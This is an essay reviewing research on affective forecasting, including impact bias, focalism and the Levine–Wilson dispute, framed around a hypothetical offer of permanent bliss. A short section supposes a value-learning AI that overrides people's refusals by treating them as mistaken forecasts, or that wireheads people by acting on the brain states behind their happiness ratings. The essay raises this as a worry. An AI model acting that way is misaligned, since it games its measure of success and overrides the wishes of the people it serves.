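# Errors in Predicting How Radically New Experiences Will Feel, and What They Mean for Judgments About Permanent Bliss

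## What it means to predict a feeling, and what permanent bliss would be

Affective forecasting is the prediction of one's own future feelings. People do it whenever they choose a job, a flat or a spouse partly because of how they expect to feel afterwards. Since the 1990s, psychologists have compared such predictions with the feelings that followed, mostly for events that many people have experienced, such as exam results, elections, break-ups and lost football matches. Their findings are also relevant to choices about experiences that nobody has had.

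Suppose a doctor offers Ruth, who is forty and reasonably content, a treatment that would make her feel intensely good for the rest of her life. It is safe, and the feeling won't fade, require rising doses or end in a crash. She can't try it first, and there are no earlier patients to ask. To decide, she has to predict how it would feel and then work out how much that should count.

### The four parts of a forecast

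Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, divide a forecast into four predictions: whether the feeling will be good or bad (its valence), which emotion it will be, how intense it will be, and how long it will last. A person can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

People usually predict valence correctly, meaning whether an experience will feel good or bad. In a simulated dating game that Wilson and Gilbert describe, college students competed for a hypothetical date. Every student asked to predict their mood expected to feel better after winning than after losing, and on average the winners did feel better than the losers. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) finds so little error in predictions of valence that it leaves valence out of its list of biases. Wilson and Gilbert allow an exception for first encounters, because someone who expects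 a roller coaster to be thrilling may find it horrible.

Predicting which emotion we will feel is harder, at least in socially complicated situations. People know that a snarling wolf will frighten them and a filthy toilet will disgust them. But when researchers described a job interview with sexually harassing questions to a group of women, the women mostly predicted anger, while other women who sat through such an interview mostly felt fear. Distance in time also seems to matter. Students who imagined a good day tomorrow included some trouble, such as a chemistry test, while those who imagined a good day a year away made it entirely pleasant. A forecast of lifelong bliss is both very distant and uniform, so Ruth's picture of it may be too simple.

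The intensity of a feeling over time is best thought of as a curve that rises after an event, peaks and then declines. A forecaster can misjudge the speed of the rise, the height of the peak or the speed of the decline, and most studies can't distinguish these mistakes. College football fans, for example, overestimated how happy they would be the day after a win. They may have expected too high a peak or too slow a decline, and a single rating taken the next day can't show which. Wilson and Gilbert therefore use a broad term, impact bias, for overestimating the lasting effect of an event on one's feelings. They consider it the most common error in predicting feelings, though later researchers dispute its size.

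People often base a decision on how long they expect a feeling to last. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues illustrated this in 1998 with marriage and divorce. Nearly everyone knows that marriage is joyful and divorce is painful, and people act on their beliefs about how long the joy or pain will last. Ruth's case is unusual because, under the terms of the offer, the feeling is good and it lasts. If she believes those terms, she only has to predict which good feeling it is and how strong it would be.

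### Two ways of being accurate

The simplest way to score a forecast is by its signed error, which is the forecast minus the experience, with both rated on the same scale. Here are four invented pairs of ratings, where 0 is neutral and 10 is as good as life gets.

| Event | Forecast | Experience | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week by the sea | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| A friend's wedding | 8 | 5 | +3 |
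| A new bicycle | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| A free afternoon | 4 | 3 | +1 |

All four forecasts are too high, by 2.5 points on average. Psychologists would call that poor absolute accuracy, meaning that the predicted level of feeling is far from the experienced level. But the forecasts rank the experiences in the right order. Each experience equals half the forecast plus one, so the correlation between the two columns, which measures relative accuracy, is a perfect 1. A forecaster can also get the average right and the order wrong. If the experiences had been 4, 6, 8 and 10, the average error would have been zero, which would not have revealed that the forecasts ranked them in exactly the reverse order.

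The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* describes how Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalyzed the raw data from 11 articles, covering 16 studies and 1,074 people. They found that people were better at relative than at absolute prediction. In Gosling's example, clients of a clinic that gives HIV test results may generally overestimate how upset they will be, but their forecasts can still show the staff which clients will take bad news hardest. Dore et al. (2016) scored people on both measures when they studied forecasts, over several years, of feelings about the September 11 attacks.

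Mathieu and Gosling's result is about ranking people who face the same event. Ruth has to rank two situations for one person, which is a different skill, and a group's predictions could rank its members correctly even if each member was bad at ranking situations. How much accuracy Ruth needs depends on what she cares about. If only feeling matters to her, a correct ranking is enough, and the offer all but guarantees that bliss ranks above her present life. But if she weighs feeling against something else, such as her work or a daughter who needs a mother able to notice when things go wrong, she needs absolute accuracy, because she has to know how much better bliss would feel.

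On a scale from very bad to very good, exaggerating how good an event will feel produces a positive error and exaggerating how bad it will feel produces a negative one, so the two can cancel out in an average. Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, asked 295 people to forecast, on a scale from 1 to 10, how they would feel just after a personal event four weeks away. The events included a grandson's first birthday and the day someone would have to give their family a bad diagnosis. The average forecast was 6.99 and the average experience 7.49, a signed error (forecast minus experience) of about minus half a point. Because that average combines pleasant and unpleasant events, it can't show whether people exaggerated or played down how they would feel.

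### Four verdicts on the same life

"How it felt" is ambiguous. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) separates several things that economists had all called utility. One is the pleasure or distress of a single moment, which a person can report as it happens. Another is the total for an episode, which can be worked out from a record of such moments. The paper distinguishes both from the person's later evaluation of the episode (remembered utility), their earlier belief about it (predicted utility), and the weight it gets in their choices (decision utility).

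Their opening example shows how poorly a person's choices can reflect his welfare. A man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which shocks him. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. Anyone who inferred his welfare from his choices would conclude that the toasters are equally good for him.

For the total, Kahneman and colleagues propose a rule and derive it from three conditions. Adding a neutral stretch of time to an episode changes nothing. Improving a moment never makes the total worse. And replacing one part of an episode with a better part improves the whole. Given these, plus some technical assumptions, totals must rank episodes by

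U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the feeling at time t and v is a function that never decreases and assigns zero to a neutral feeling. In words: convert each moment's feeling into a value and add up over time. If bliss holds steady at level b for T years, the total is v(b) × T, and twice as many years are worth twice as much.

How people remember an episode can differ from the sum of what they felt during it. In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt, though less for most of them. The longer trial involved more pain in total, yet 69 per cent chose it when asked which they would repeat. Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak-end rule, which says that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most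 intense moment and its last moments, and that its length has little effect. Among colonoscopy patients, the correlation between the length of the procedure and the patient's later rating of it was only 0.03.

The peak-end rule would give thirty years of steady bliss the same score as thirty minutes of it. This extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used short episodes in which people sat passively. The subjects also readily agreed that duration matters once someone drew their attention to it. Still, the rule suggests that people who imagine bliss by recalling their happiest hours are relying on memories that largely leave out duration.

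Memory also influences what people do next. The Psychologist reports a 2003 study in which Derrick Wirtz and colleagues compared the enjoyment that 41 students expected from their spring break, recorded during it and remembered afterwards. Only the remembered enjoyment directly predicted whether a student wanted to repeat the trip.

People can choose an option they expect to make them less happy because they value other things, not just because they misremember how past experiences felt. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, gave people pairs of options and asked which would make them happier and which they would choose. One pair was an $80,000 job with reasonable hours and about seven and a half hours' sleep, and a $140,000 job with unusual hours. The two answers usually agreed, but there were systematic reversals, which a sense of purpose,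 control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain. The choices were hypothetical and the study measured predicted rather than actual happiness, but it does show that some people knowingly choose the option they expect to make them less happy.

A doctor of twenty-five might expect to love a career in a remote clinic, yet ratings collected several times a day throughout that career might show mostly tiredness. At seventy, after a well-attended farewell party, she might remember the years as wonderful. Both her forecast and her memory would then be wrong about her experience. If she saw her ratings beside those from a more cheerful career in the city, she might still choose the clinic again because of the patients. That choice need not be a mistake, because it is a judgment about what was worth doing. *Back to Kahneman* (Read, 2024) makes a similar point with van Gogh,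 whose life may have felt worse than an unremarkable one and who might have preferred it anyway. Kahneman and colleagues had allowed for this, saying that their measure applies only where a separate value judgment makes felt experience the relevant standard.

### What permanent bliss includes and leaves open

Permanent bliss is a hypothetical lasting state of intense good feeling. By definition, it is safe, never fades, and causes neither tolerance (needing more for the same effect) nor withdrawal. No known drug or way of life meets these conditions. They are meant to remove the ordinary reasons for refusing, such as the belief that the bliss would wear off.

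The definition doesn't specify what the person does all day. In an active version, Ruth keeps her job, friends and quarrels, and everything feels far better than it does now. In a passive version, pleasure replaces ordinary life, and she lies somewhere comfortable and enjoys it. If feelings can be measured on a scale with equal steps, let u(t) be her level of feeling at time t in her present life. The active version adds a constant c to every moment, giving u(t) + c, while the passive version replaces u(t) with a fixed level b. If c equals b minus her present average, the two lives contain the same total feeling. Someone who would accept the active version but refuse the passive one when the totals are equal must care about something besides the total.

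In the active version, some moments must still feel better than others. Kahneman and colleagues describe pleasure as a "go" signal and pain as a "stop" signal, which makes a person take the weight off a wounded foot. If every moment felt equally superb, Ruth would need some other way to notice the wound. Raising the pleasure of every moment by the same amount avoids this problem, at least in theory, because the worse moments still feel worse than the better ones.

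Bliss can also differ in arousal, meaning how stirred up body and mind are. Ecstasy is high in arousal and serenity is low, and either could be intensely good. Two people who turn down "permanent bliss" may be turning down different things, one imagining constant excitement and the other constant calm. A survey that doesn't specify which kind of bliss is on offer will average answers about different states.

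Even once we settle which version of permanent bliss Ruth is rating, her number is doubtful. Adding up moments requires a scale that keeps the same meaning throughout, and Kahneman and colleagues concede that this probably fails when the situations are radically different, such as a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult. It is also unclear whether anyone can predict such a new feeling at all.

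### When the answers become data for an AI

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, statements or ratings and acts on the inference. Suppose such a system makes Ruth's offer to ten thousand people and most refuse. It could interpret the same refusals in two ways. If it treats them as forecasts that bliss would feel disappointing, it has grounds to correct the forecasts and continue with the offer. If it treats them as evidence of non-hedonic values, which are things people care about apart from how life feels, it has grounds to accept the refusals.

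A related worry is wireheading, which means producing the signal of happiness directly, without the things that normally cause happiness. A system designed to produce high happiness ratings could improve people's lives, or it could act on the brain states behind the ratings and produce something close to passive bliss. The second approach would succeed for someone who wants passive bliss, but if Ruth has refused it, the system would have failed her and her ratings would never show it.

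## Impact bias: do people overestimate how events will affect them?

Much of the early evidence for the impact bias comes from *Immune Neglect* by Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998). They called the error the durability bias because they thought people might predict the strength of a feeling fairly well but still misjudge how long it would last. The newer name, impact bias, covers overestimates of both strength and duration, and psychologists have since argued about whether people make both mistakes.

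### Break-ups, tenure and an election

Gilbert and colleagues analyzed answers from 532 students at the University of Texas at Austin, who rated how happy they were in general from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy). The 194 students who had never been through a break-up also predicted how happy they would be in general two months after one. On average they predicted 3.89, compared with their current rating of 5.27. But the 36 students who had broken up within the past two months reported an average of 5.42, and the 302 with older break-ups reported 5.46. Students who had been through a break-up were therefore about as happy as those who had not, and about 1.5 points happier than the latter had predicted they would be after one.

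Forecasts about starting a relationship were much more accurate. Single students predicted that their happiness six months after finding a partner would be 5.79. Students who had been with someone for up to six months reported 5.91, and those in longer relationships reported 5.71.

Gilbert and colleagues also studied a more serious disappointment, the denial of tenure. Tenure is a permanent post that an American university grants or refuses its junior professors. The researchers wrote to people who had worked in one university's liberal arts departments. The 33 assistant professors who replied predicted their general happiness at various points in the ten years after getting or being denied tenure. Another 67 people had already been considered for tenure, 47 of them successfully, and reported how happy they were now.

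| Time since the decision | Outcome | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 years | Won tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Up to 5 years | Lost tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| 6 to 10 years | Won tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| 6 to 10 years | Lost tenure | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The forecasters expected people who got tenure to be 2.48 points happier over the first five years than people who were denied it. The gap the two groups reported was 0.53 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The forecasts for later years were about right, so the forecasters knew the disappointment would fade but expected it to take longer than it did. However, only seven respondents had been denied tenure within the previous five years, and Gilbert and colleagues urge caution about the lack of a difference.

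Both studies compare one group's forecasts with another group's feelings, and the groups may differ. People who would take a break-up badly may try harder to keep their partners, and professors who dread being denied tenure may work harder and get it. Some of the students who had broken up had presumably chosen to end the relationship, while the forecasters may have imagined their partner leaving them.

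To get around this, the researchers questioned 57 voters as they left a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them a month later. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost, had rated their happiness at 5.00 before the result and predicted 4.07 for a month after a defeat, but they reported 5.33. Supporters of the winner, George Bush, predicted 4.90 and reported 4.40, a difference that could easily be chance. The sample is tiny, but the same people made the forecasts and had the feelings, and none of them could choose the outcome.

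Across the three studies, people overestimated mainly the effects of bad events. The average size of the bias, expressed as a correlation where zero means no bias, was between .38 and .41 for bad events and between .02 and .12 for good ones. Gilbert and colleagues suspected the cause was coping that people don't notice, which softens disappointments but does nothing comparable to pleasures. These studies are therefore weak evidence that people exaggerate how much good events will do for them, and Ruth's treatment is supposed to be a very good event. In later studies, people did overestimate the effects of some good events, such as the football wins that Wilson and Gilbert describe.

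### Predicting one feeling and reporting another

Suppose a researcher asks Ruth how happy she would feel in general three days after her car was stolen. She may well answer by imagining how she would feel about the car. Later, her car really is stolen, and three days afterward the researcher phones and asks only how happy she is in general. Ruth is thinking about lunch and says she is fine. Her forecast now seems far too gloomy, even if she predicted exactly how she would feel whenever she thought about the car.

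Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that the usual method of studying forecasts can lead to this mix-up, because researchers ask for a prediction right after describing an event, and later ask about general happiness without mentioning the event. The mix-up differs from focalism because Ruth, in the example, never predicted her general mood. In focalism, a person understands the question but wrongly expects the event to dominate their mood.

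People's feelings about an event can differ greatly from their feelings in general. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people kept electronic diaries of their emotions for several days, a few months before and a few months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Their everyday emotions were no different afterward, but when the researchers asked how they felt about the attacks, they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger.

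Levine and colleagues tested their objection on the 2008 presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, students in California, Texas and Washington, DC imagined that it was a few days after the election and Barack Obama had won. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general, and half how happy they would feel about his victory, on a scale from 1 to 9. One to three days after he won, the researchers asked half of each group how happy they were in general and the other half how happy they felt about the result. The analysis covered the 394 students who clearly preferred one candidate.

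Students made almost the same predictions whether they were asked about their happiness in general or their feelings about the election result. Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 for general happiness and 7.50 for their feelings about his victory, while John McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06. The wording of the later question did make a large difference. Students who reported their general happiness showed the impact bias. Obama's supporters were less happy than they had predicted, by about half a standard deviation (the typical spread of people's ratings), and McCain's supporters were less unhappy, by about 1.4 standard deviations. Among students who reported their feelings about the result, McCain's supporters felt as bad as they had predicted, and Obama's supporters felt slightly better than they had predicted.

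The correlation between forecast and experience was .89 with the specific question and .30 with the general one. The .89 is high partly because it pools supporters of both candidates, and anyone who knows which candidate they support can predict whether his victory will please them. Students who reported their general happiness had a similar advantage, but it helped them much less because the election had so little effect on their mood.

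To test whether people misread the question, Levine and colleagues asked 99 students the general version about an imagined future election, then asked what they had taken it to mean. The students chose between a general and a specific reading twice, with different wordings. 75 per cent said they had been predicting their feelings about the election the first time, and 81 per cent the second. In a similar study about an exam grade, the figures were 63 and 57 per cent. Some of these answers may be unreliable, because the specific readings repeated more words from the question, which could have made them more attractive. Still, students who chose the specific reading had already made more extreme forecasts. In the election study, they had predicted a happiness of 7.74, compared with 7.04 for those who chose the general reading, based on the first pair of options.

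Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed how students understood the question. Two weeks before a psychology exam, 181 students predicted how happy they would be in general during the week after they received their grade. Half first answered two extra questions: how happy they would feel about the grade, and whether it would affect their overall mood. Because these students had just described their feelings about the grade, they could infer that the next question was about their happiness in general.

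Most students then got a lower grade than they had expected. On a scale from 1 to 9, those who had answered only the usual question predicted an average of 4.42 for how a disappointing grade would feel, and later reported 6.36. Those who had answered the extra questions predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03. Clarifying the question reduced the exaggeration by about two thirds, from 1.94 points to 0.63, but the remaining error was still statistically significant. The few students who did better than expected after answering only the usual question had also exaggerated, predicting 8.27 and reporting 6.55.

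Forecasts about the grade itself were close on average. Students with a disappointing grade had predicted a happiness of 4.34 about it and reported 4.04. But the correlation between forecasts and feelings about the grade was only .31, compared with .89 in the election study, so the forecasts were a poor guide to which students would feel worst. Levine and colleagues point out that "a lower grade than expected" covered everything from a slight drop to failing the exam, so students had to predict their feelings without knowing how low the grade would be.

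### The reply and the disputed numbers

Levine and colleagues also combined the results of 84 studies, with 9,870 participants, in a meta-analysis. They measured the bias as the gap between forecast and experience in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The average gap over all the studies was 0.55, but it varied a great deal depending on what people were later asked about their feelings and when. It was 0.80 when people reported their general feelings after a delay. In every other case it was smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

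Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted them, classified studies badly, averaged over conditions designed to have opposite effects, and misread the direction of the error in some of the studies they included. Wilson and Gilbert wrote that the claim that people predict intensity well would fail once these mistakes were corrected.

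The rejoinder by Levine, Lench and colleagues, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), gives some of the figures Wilson and Gilbert calculated instead. These figures are for the two cases in which people reported their feelings about the event itself.

| What people reported, and when | Levine and colleagues' estimate | Wilson and Gilbert's estimate |
|---|---|---|
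| General feelings, after a delay | 0.80 | |
| General feelings, immediately | 0.16 | |
| Feelings about the event, after a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Feelings about the event, immediately | −0.01 | 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies |

The estimate of 0.53 excludes experiments designed to reduce the bias, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn how people forecast without help. The change from −0.01 to 0.50 depends more on judgment. In one set of studies, people predicted how they would feel about the price of something they bought. Wilson and Gilbert treated the price as bad news for all the buyers, but Levine and colleagues objected that some were pleased with it. Each of these two averages comes from only seven studies, so a few such decisions can change it substantially. Levine and colleagues maintain that even with Wilson and Gilbert's changes, the bias remains larger for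 general feelings after a delay. That supports the claim they set out to test, but it does not show that the bias disappears when people report their feelings about an event.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a delay, and one experiment shows why this matters. In the original version, Gilbert and colleagues had 143 female students read about a baby who suffocated when a portable playpen collapsed. Most read only a summary and predicted how fearful and worried they would feel after reading the full newspaper article. The others read the article, which the researchers had invented, and rated their feelings on the same scale from 1 to 9.

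In one version of the article careless adults were to blame, and in the other nobody was. Forecasters expected their distress to rise by 2.21 points after reading the first version and 2.42 after the second. Readers' distress rose by only 0.12 and 1.34 points, respectively. Wilson and Gilbert considered this a strong case because the readers had just finished the article and must still have been thinking about it. But before rating their feelings, the readers had answered two questions about how well written the story was and how well it held their attention.

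Levine and colleagues ran a similar experiment for their rejoinder to test whether those questions had made a difference. Their 94 forecasters predicted a distress of 4.92 on a 9-point scale. Readers reported 4.33 if they rated their feelings immediately, 3.41 if they first answered the two questions, and 2.93 if they first watched a neutral two-minute video. The short distraction of the video increased the forecasters' error from 0.59 points to 1.99.

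Levine and colleagues conclude that there was no significant bias when people rated their feelings immediately. But those ratings were 0.29 of a standard deviation lower than the forecasts, and a larger experiment might have found that difference significant. The result also gives some support to Wilson and Gilbert. If two minutes of neutral video remove so much distress, a person who expects to be upset "after reading" is badly wrong about most of that period. The forecasters predicted their initial distress roughly correctly but misjudged how soon it would pass, which is close to what Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 1998.

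Wilson and Gilbert also objected that misreading the question might itself be a form of focalism. Someone who expects an election to be constantly on their mind would naturally take a question about their general happiness to be about the election. Levine and colleagues tested this and found that students who considered the election more important were not noticeably more likely to misread the question. In the exam experiment, the clarifying questions made forecasts more moderate without making students expect to think less about their grade. When people imagined a fatal accident at a space station, expecting to think about it and misreading the question each independently made forecasts more extreme. So misreading seems to be a real problem separate from focalism, although these were fairly rough measures of focalism.

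By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed about less than their papers' titles suggest. Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much events will affect their overall well-being, expect to think about an event more than they do, and often fail to foresee how quickly they will adapt. They also accept that their clarifying questions reduced the bias without eliminating it. But they deny that people generally misjudge how strongly they will feel while thinking about an event. Wilson and Gilbert maintain that people overestimate this too.

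Levine and colleagues add that an accurate forecast of a strong but infrequent feeling can be what someone needs to make a decision. Parents who lost a child years ago may be as happy as before on most days and feel extreme distress only when they think about the death. The recovery in their average mood is no reason for them to worry less about their other children playing in traffic.

### Forecasts of ordinary days

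Most of this research is about unusual events. Patel and Urry criticize that emphasis in *Discrete and Dimensional Approaches to Affective Forecasting Errors* (2024), and Moeck, Grewal and colleagues addressed it with two studies of everyday forecasts in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (2026). The first study followed 209 adults in Australia for a week. Their phones prompted them nine times a day to rate how peaceful, relaxed, excited, enthusiastic, sad, dull, anxious and irritated they felt at that moment, from 0 to 100. Every evening they predicted how they would feel the next day and then rated how they had felt that day. They also predicted their feelings for the whole week before it began and reported at the end how they had felt.

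This design compares every forecast with both what people reported in the moment and what they later said they had felt. The table gives the average signed errors.

| Forecast | Compared with ratings in the moment | Compared with later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's positive feelings | +3.3 | +2.1 |
| Tomorrow's negative feelings | +5.7 | −0.2 (could be chance) |
| Next week's positive feelings | +3.3 | −2.2 (could be chance) |
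| Next week's negative feelings | +16.0 | +8.1 |

The daily errors are small for a 100-point scale, but the weekly error for negative feelings is not. People expected a level of 39.7 and averaged 23.7 in the moment, so they predicted about two thirds more bad feeling than they had. Practice may explain some of the difference between the daily and weekly forecasts, since people made the weekly forecast once, before they began recording their moods, but made daily forecasts night after night. Other studies of weekly forecasts also found that people expected too much of both kinds of feeling, according to Moeck and colleagues, but one study of two-week forecasts found that they expected too little of both.

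How large the bias appears therefore depends on whether experience is measured by reports made at the time or by later memories. People remembered their days and weeks as containing more negative feeling than they had reported at the time, and their forecasts were closer to the memories. Moeck and colleagues suggest that forecasts and recollections both rely on memory, which has its own biases. If experience is measured as the sum of its moments, as Kahneman and colleagues proposed, the ratings made at the time are the right comparison and the bias is larger. But people answered only 71 per cent of the prompts for these ratings. If they ignored their phones during arguments and crises, the averages would leave out some of their worst moments.

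Derrick Wirtz and colleagues found the same pattern when they studied students' spring breaks. The students both predicted and remembered stronger feelings than they reported while they were away. Moeck and colleagues note that this was true of unpleasant feelings as well as pleasant ones.

Levine and Wilson also disagreed about the spring-break study. Levine and colleagues' meta-analysis lists its bias as 0.00. Apparently they counted the holiday as a good event, so expecting too much pleasure counted as overestimating its effect, expecting too much displeasure counted as underestimating it, and the two canceled out. Wilson and Gilbert counted both as overestimates. Their reading seems more informative for this study, since people made both errors even though the average was zero. But Levine and colleagues reply that Wilson and Gilbert applied this rule only to this study, and that applying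 it to other events with mixed feelings would have reversed the bias in some of Wilson and Gilbert's best-known studies.

Relative accuracy was better in Moeck and colleagues' study. People who predicted more positive feeling than others generally felt more of it, and when someone predicted a better day than usual, they usually had one. This second result is closer to the kind of ranking Ruth needs, but the relationship was fairly weak. When a person's forecast for tomorrow was 20 points more positive than usual, their ratings the next day were only about 5 points more positive than usual. A forecast of an unusually good day was therefore usually right about the direction but much less informative about the amount. This doesn't mean that people exaggerate fourfold, because unforeseen events and imprecise ratings also weaken the relationship.

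Weekly forecasts also predicted who would feel better or worse in the moment during the week, but not how people rated the week afterwards. This may be partly because a programming error left the researchers with only 157 people for the latter comparison.

Mathieu and Gosling's reanalysis of earlier studies also suggests that relative accuracy is modest. Levine and colleagues report that the average correlation between forecast and experience was only .28, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in how people felt.

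Moeck and colleagues also looked at the eight emotions separately. People overestimated how excited and enthusiastic they would feel the next day. Their forecasts of how relaxed and peaceful they would feel were about right, and in one analysis too low. If the same is true of stronger feelings, someone imagining a permanently ecstatic life may be more likely to overestimate how good it would feel than someone imagining a permanently serene one. But ordinary weekdays are very different from permanent bliss, and Moeck and colleagues call their evidence about arousal tentative.

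Their other study concerned specific events. Each morning for two weeks, 69 people (local college students and Stanford University alumni) named the thing they were least looking forward to that day and predicted how it would make them feel, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). In the evening they rated how it had made them feel. They slightly overestimated their negative feelings, by 0.16 points, and slightly underestimated their positive feelings, by 0.15. Moeck and colleagues had expected errors in these directions, based on a theory by Buechel and colleagues about when people overestimate or underestimate their feelings.

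The events were mild. Negative feeling averaged 1.71, only 0.71 above "not at all", so an error of 0.16 means that people overestimated it by a little over a fifth. The errors for boredom and anxiety were about twice as large, while forecasts of sadness and disgust were accurate on average. Relative accuracy was better than in the study of whole days. When a person expected an event to be one point more unpleasant than their usual dreaded event, it turned out about half a point more unpleasant.

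Moeck and colleagues mention some problems with this study. People rated their feelings at the end of the day, when the event might have been over for hours, and only after saying whether it had gone as expected, which might have influenced their ratings. The study also had no pleasant events, so it can't show whether people also overestimate how good the pleasant parts of an ordinary day will feel.

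### Which form of the bias survives

The best-supported form of the impact bias is that people overestimate how much a single event will change their general mood some time later. Both sides of the dispute accept this, and the bias remained in the exam experiment after the clarifying questions, at about a third of its usual size. That reduction was found in one experiment with one disappointing grade, so it shouldn't be applied to every published estimate. But the average of 0.80 standard deviations for such forecasts probably reflects some misunderstanding of the question, so it is better treated as a high estimate of people's actual error.

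There is much weaker evidence that people overestimate how strongly they will feel about an event when they are thinking about it. In the experiments designed to test this, average forecasts were close to average feelings. Pooled estimates range from no error to a medium-sized one, depending on who classified the studies. People may well make this mistake about some events and not others.

The claim that people overestimate how long their feelings will last, which gave the bias its original name, is plausible but has limited direct evidence. Most researchers asked for a single later rating, which can't separate an error about duration from one about strength. Levine and colleagues count only a handful of studies that tested duration separately. In one, Wilson and colleagues (2000) found that people overestimated how often they would be in a good or bad mood after an event and how much they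 would think about it.

The surviving bias is thus mainly a mistake about how much one event will affect the rest of a person's life. Ruth doesn't have to estimate that for the treatment itself, because under the terms of the offer she will feel good whatever else she is doing. But she could still make the mistake about something she expects to lose by accepting the treatment. If she refuses because she thinks losing her job would leave her miserable for years, she is making the same kind of forecast as the assistant professors and may be wrong in the same way.

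## Focalism: attending to one thing when predicting

Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) proposed in *Focalism* that people may overestimate how long an event will affect their mood because they think too much about the event and too little about everything else that will be going on. They quote the philosopher Tatarkiewicz, who wrote that "in anticipating a coming event we have it alone in mind."

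An assistant professor wonders how she would feel a month after getting tenure. She starts by picturing the good news, which takes up nearly all her attention while she makes the forecast. Without noticing, she assumes it will still do so a month later. But by then she will have a chapter to finish, guests to cook for and a car that needs a new battery. These will take her mind off tenure, which does little for her mood while she isn't thinking about it. She could have expected distractions like these when she made the forecast, even without knowing what they would be.

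Focalism can explain why people overestimate the effects of good events as well as bad ones, whereas unnoticed coping softens only disappointments. Before the 1996 presidential election, for example, Democrats predicted that they would be much happier a week after a Clinton victory. He won, but they were no happier than before.

A small calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose a person's mood is an average of how they feel about an event and how they feel about everything else, weighted by the attention each one gets:

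mood = a × E + (1 − a) × B

Here E is the feeling while thinking about the event, B is the feeling the rest of the time, and a is the share of attention that goes to the event. Suppose Ruth is up for a promotion. She would feel 9 out of 10 whenever she thought about it and 5 otherwise. If she expects the promotion to take up 80 per cent of her attention next month, she predicts a mood of 0.80 × 9 + 0.20 × 5 = 8.2. If it takes up only 15 per cent, her mood will be 0.15 × 9 + 0.85 × 5 = 5.6. Her forecast is 2.6 points too high, even though she predicted both feelings correctly.

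In general, the error is the predicted share of attention minus the actual share, multiplied by E − B. For Ruth, that is 0.65 × 4, or 2.6. A bad event that felt like a 1 would produce an equally large error in the other direction, because she would forecast a mood of 1.8 and have one of 4.4. The formula is a simplification, since good news can cheer people up even when they are thinking about something else. But researchers could test the idea behind it by getting people to expect an event to take up less of their attention and seeing whether their forecasts become more moderate.

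### Football fans and their diaries

Wilson and colleagues tested this with 88 football fans at the University of Virginia and Virginia Tech, a month or two before their teams played each other. The fans predicted their general happiness right after a win or a loss and on each of the following seven days. They also predicted how much they would think about the game. Before making these predictions, about half filled in a "diary" that the researchers presented as part of a different study. They imagined a particular date, which fell two or three days after the game, and estimated how long they would spend on ten activities, such as studying, eating and seeing friends. Then they wrote down what they would be doing each hour that day.

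Fans who had filled in the diary expected to think less about the game in the days after it, and expected their happiness to return to normal sooner. The diary did not change how much they expected to think about the game just after it ended.

These more moderate forecasts also seem to have been more accurate. In a later season, 263 fans from the same universities rated their happiness on Mondays or Tuesdays over several weeks. They were no happier after their team had won on Saturday than after it had lost. Some listed what they had been thinking about that day, and only 3 of their 283 answers mentioned the game.

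Those were different fans and different games, so the researchers also followed 27 Virginia fans, who made their forecasts about two months before a game against the University of North Carolina. Virginia won, and the fans rated their happiness the next day on a scale from 1 to 9. The table compares their forecasts and next-day ratings with their happiness when they made the forecasts.

| Group | Predicted change after a win | Reported change | Error |
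|---|---|---|---|
| No diary | +1.43 | −0.14 | 1.57 |
| Diary | +0.08 | −0.54 | 0.62 |

The diary group's error was about 60 per cent smaller. That figure is very rough because there were so few people, and the difference between the two errors was not statistically significant on the standard test (p = .10). A test of the exact pattern the researchers had predicted was significant.

Wilson and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one thing's effect on another runs through a third, to test whether expected attention explained the diary's effect. Fans who had filled in the diary expected to think less about the game, and fans who expected to think less about it also expected the result to matter less to their happiness. Adjusting for expected thinking weakened the link between the diary and the happiness forecasts. This reduction was significant when the researchers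 combined the two forecasting studies, but not in the study of 27 fans alone. The analysis can't establish the order of events, because the diary might have made the happiness forecasts less extreme first, and fans might then have adjusted their estimates of how much they would think about the game to match.

The diary might also have worked by reminding fans of other feelings. Someone who remembers that she has to study on Sunday may expect boredom to cancel out the joy of Saturday's win. To test this, the researchers asked 73 students to imagine a collision in space that killed several astronauts and predict how they would feel. Some first filled in a diary of pleasant, unpleasant and neutral activities, and others filled in one with only neutral activities, such as cooking. Both diaries made the forecasts less gloomy, with no detectable difference between them, so apparently people only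 needed to remember that they would be busy.

In the last experiment, 62 students imagined a sudden American victory in a war with Iraq. Those who had first described a typical weekday predicted a rise in happiness of 1.08 points, compared with 2.16 for the others. None of the students guessed that this exercise was expected to moderate their forecasts, so they were probably not just trying to please the researchers. But because the collision and the war were imaginary, these two experiments can't show whether the forecasts became more accurate.

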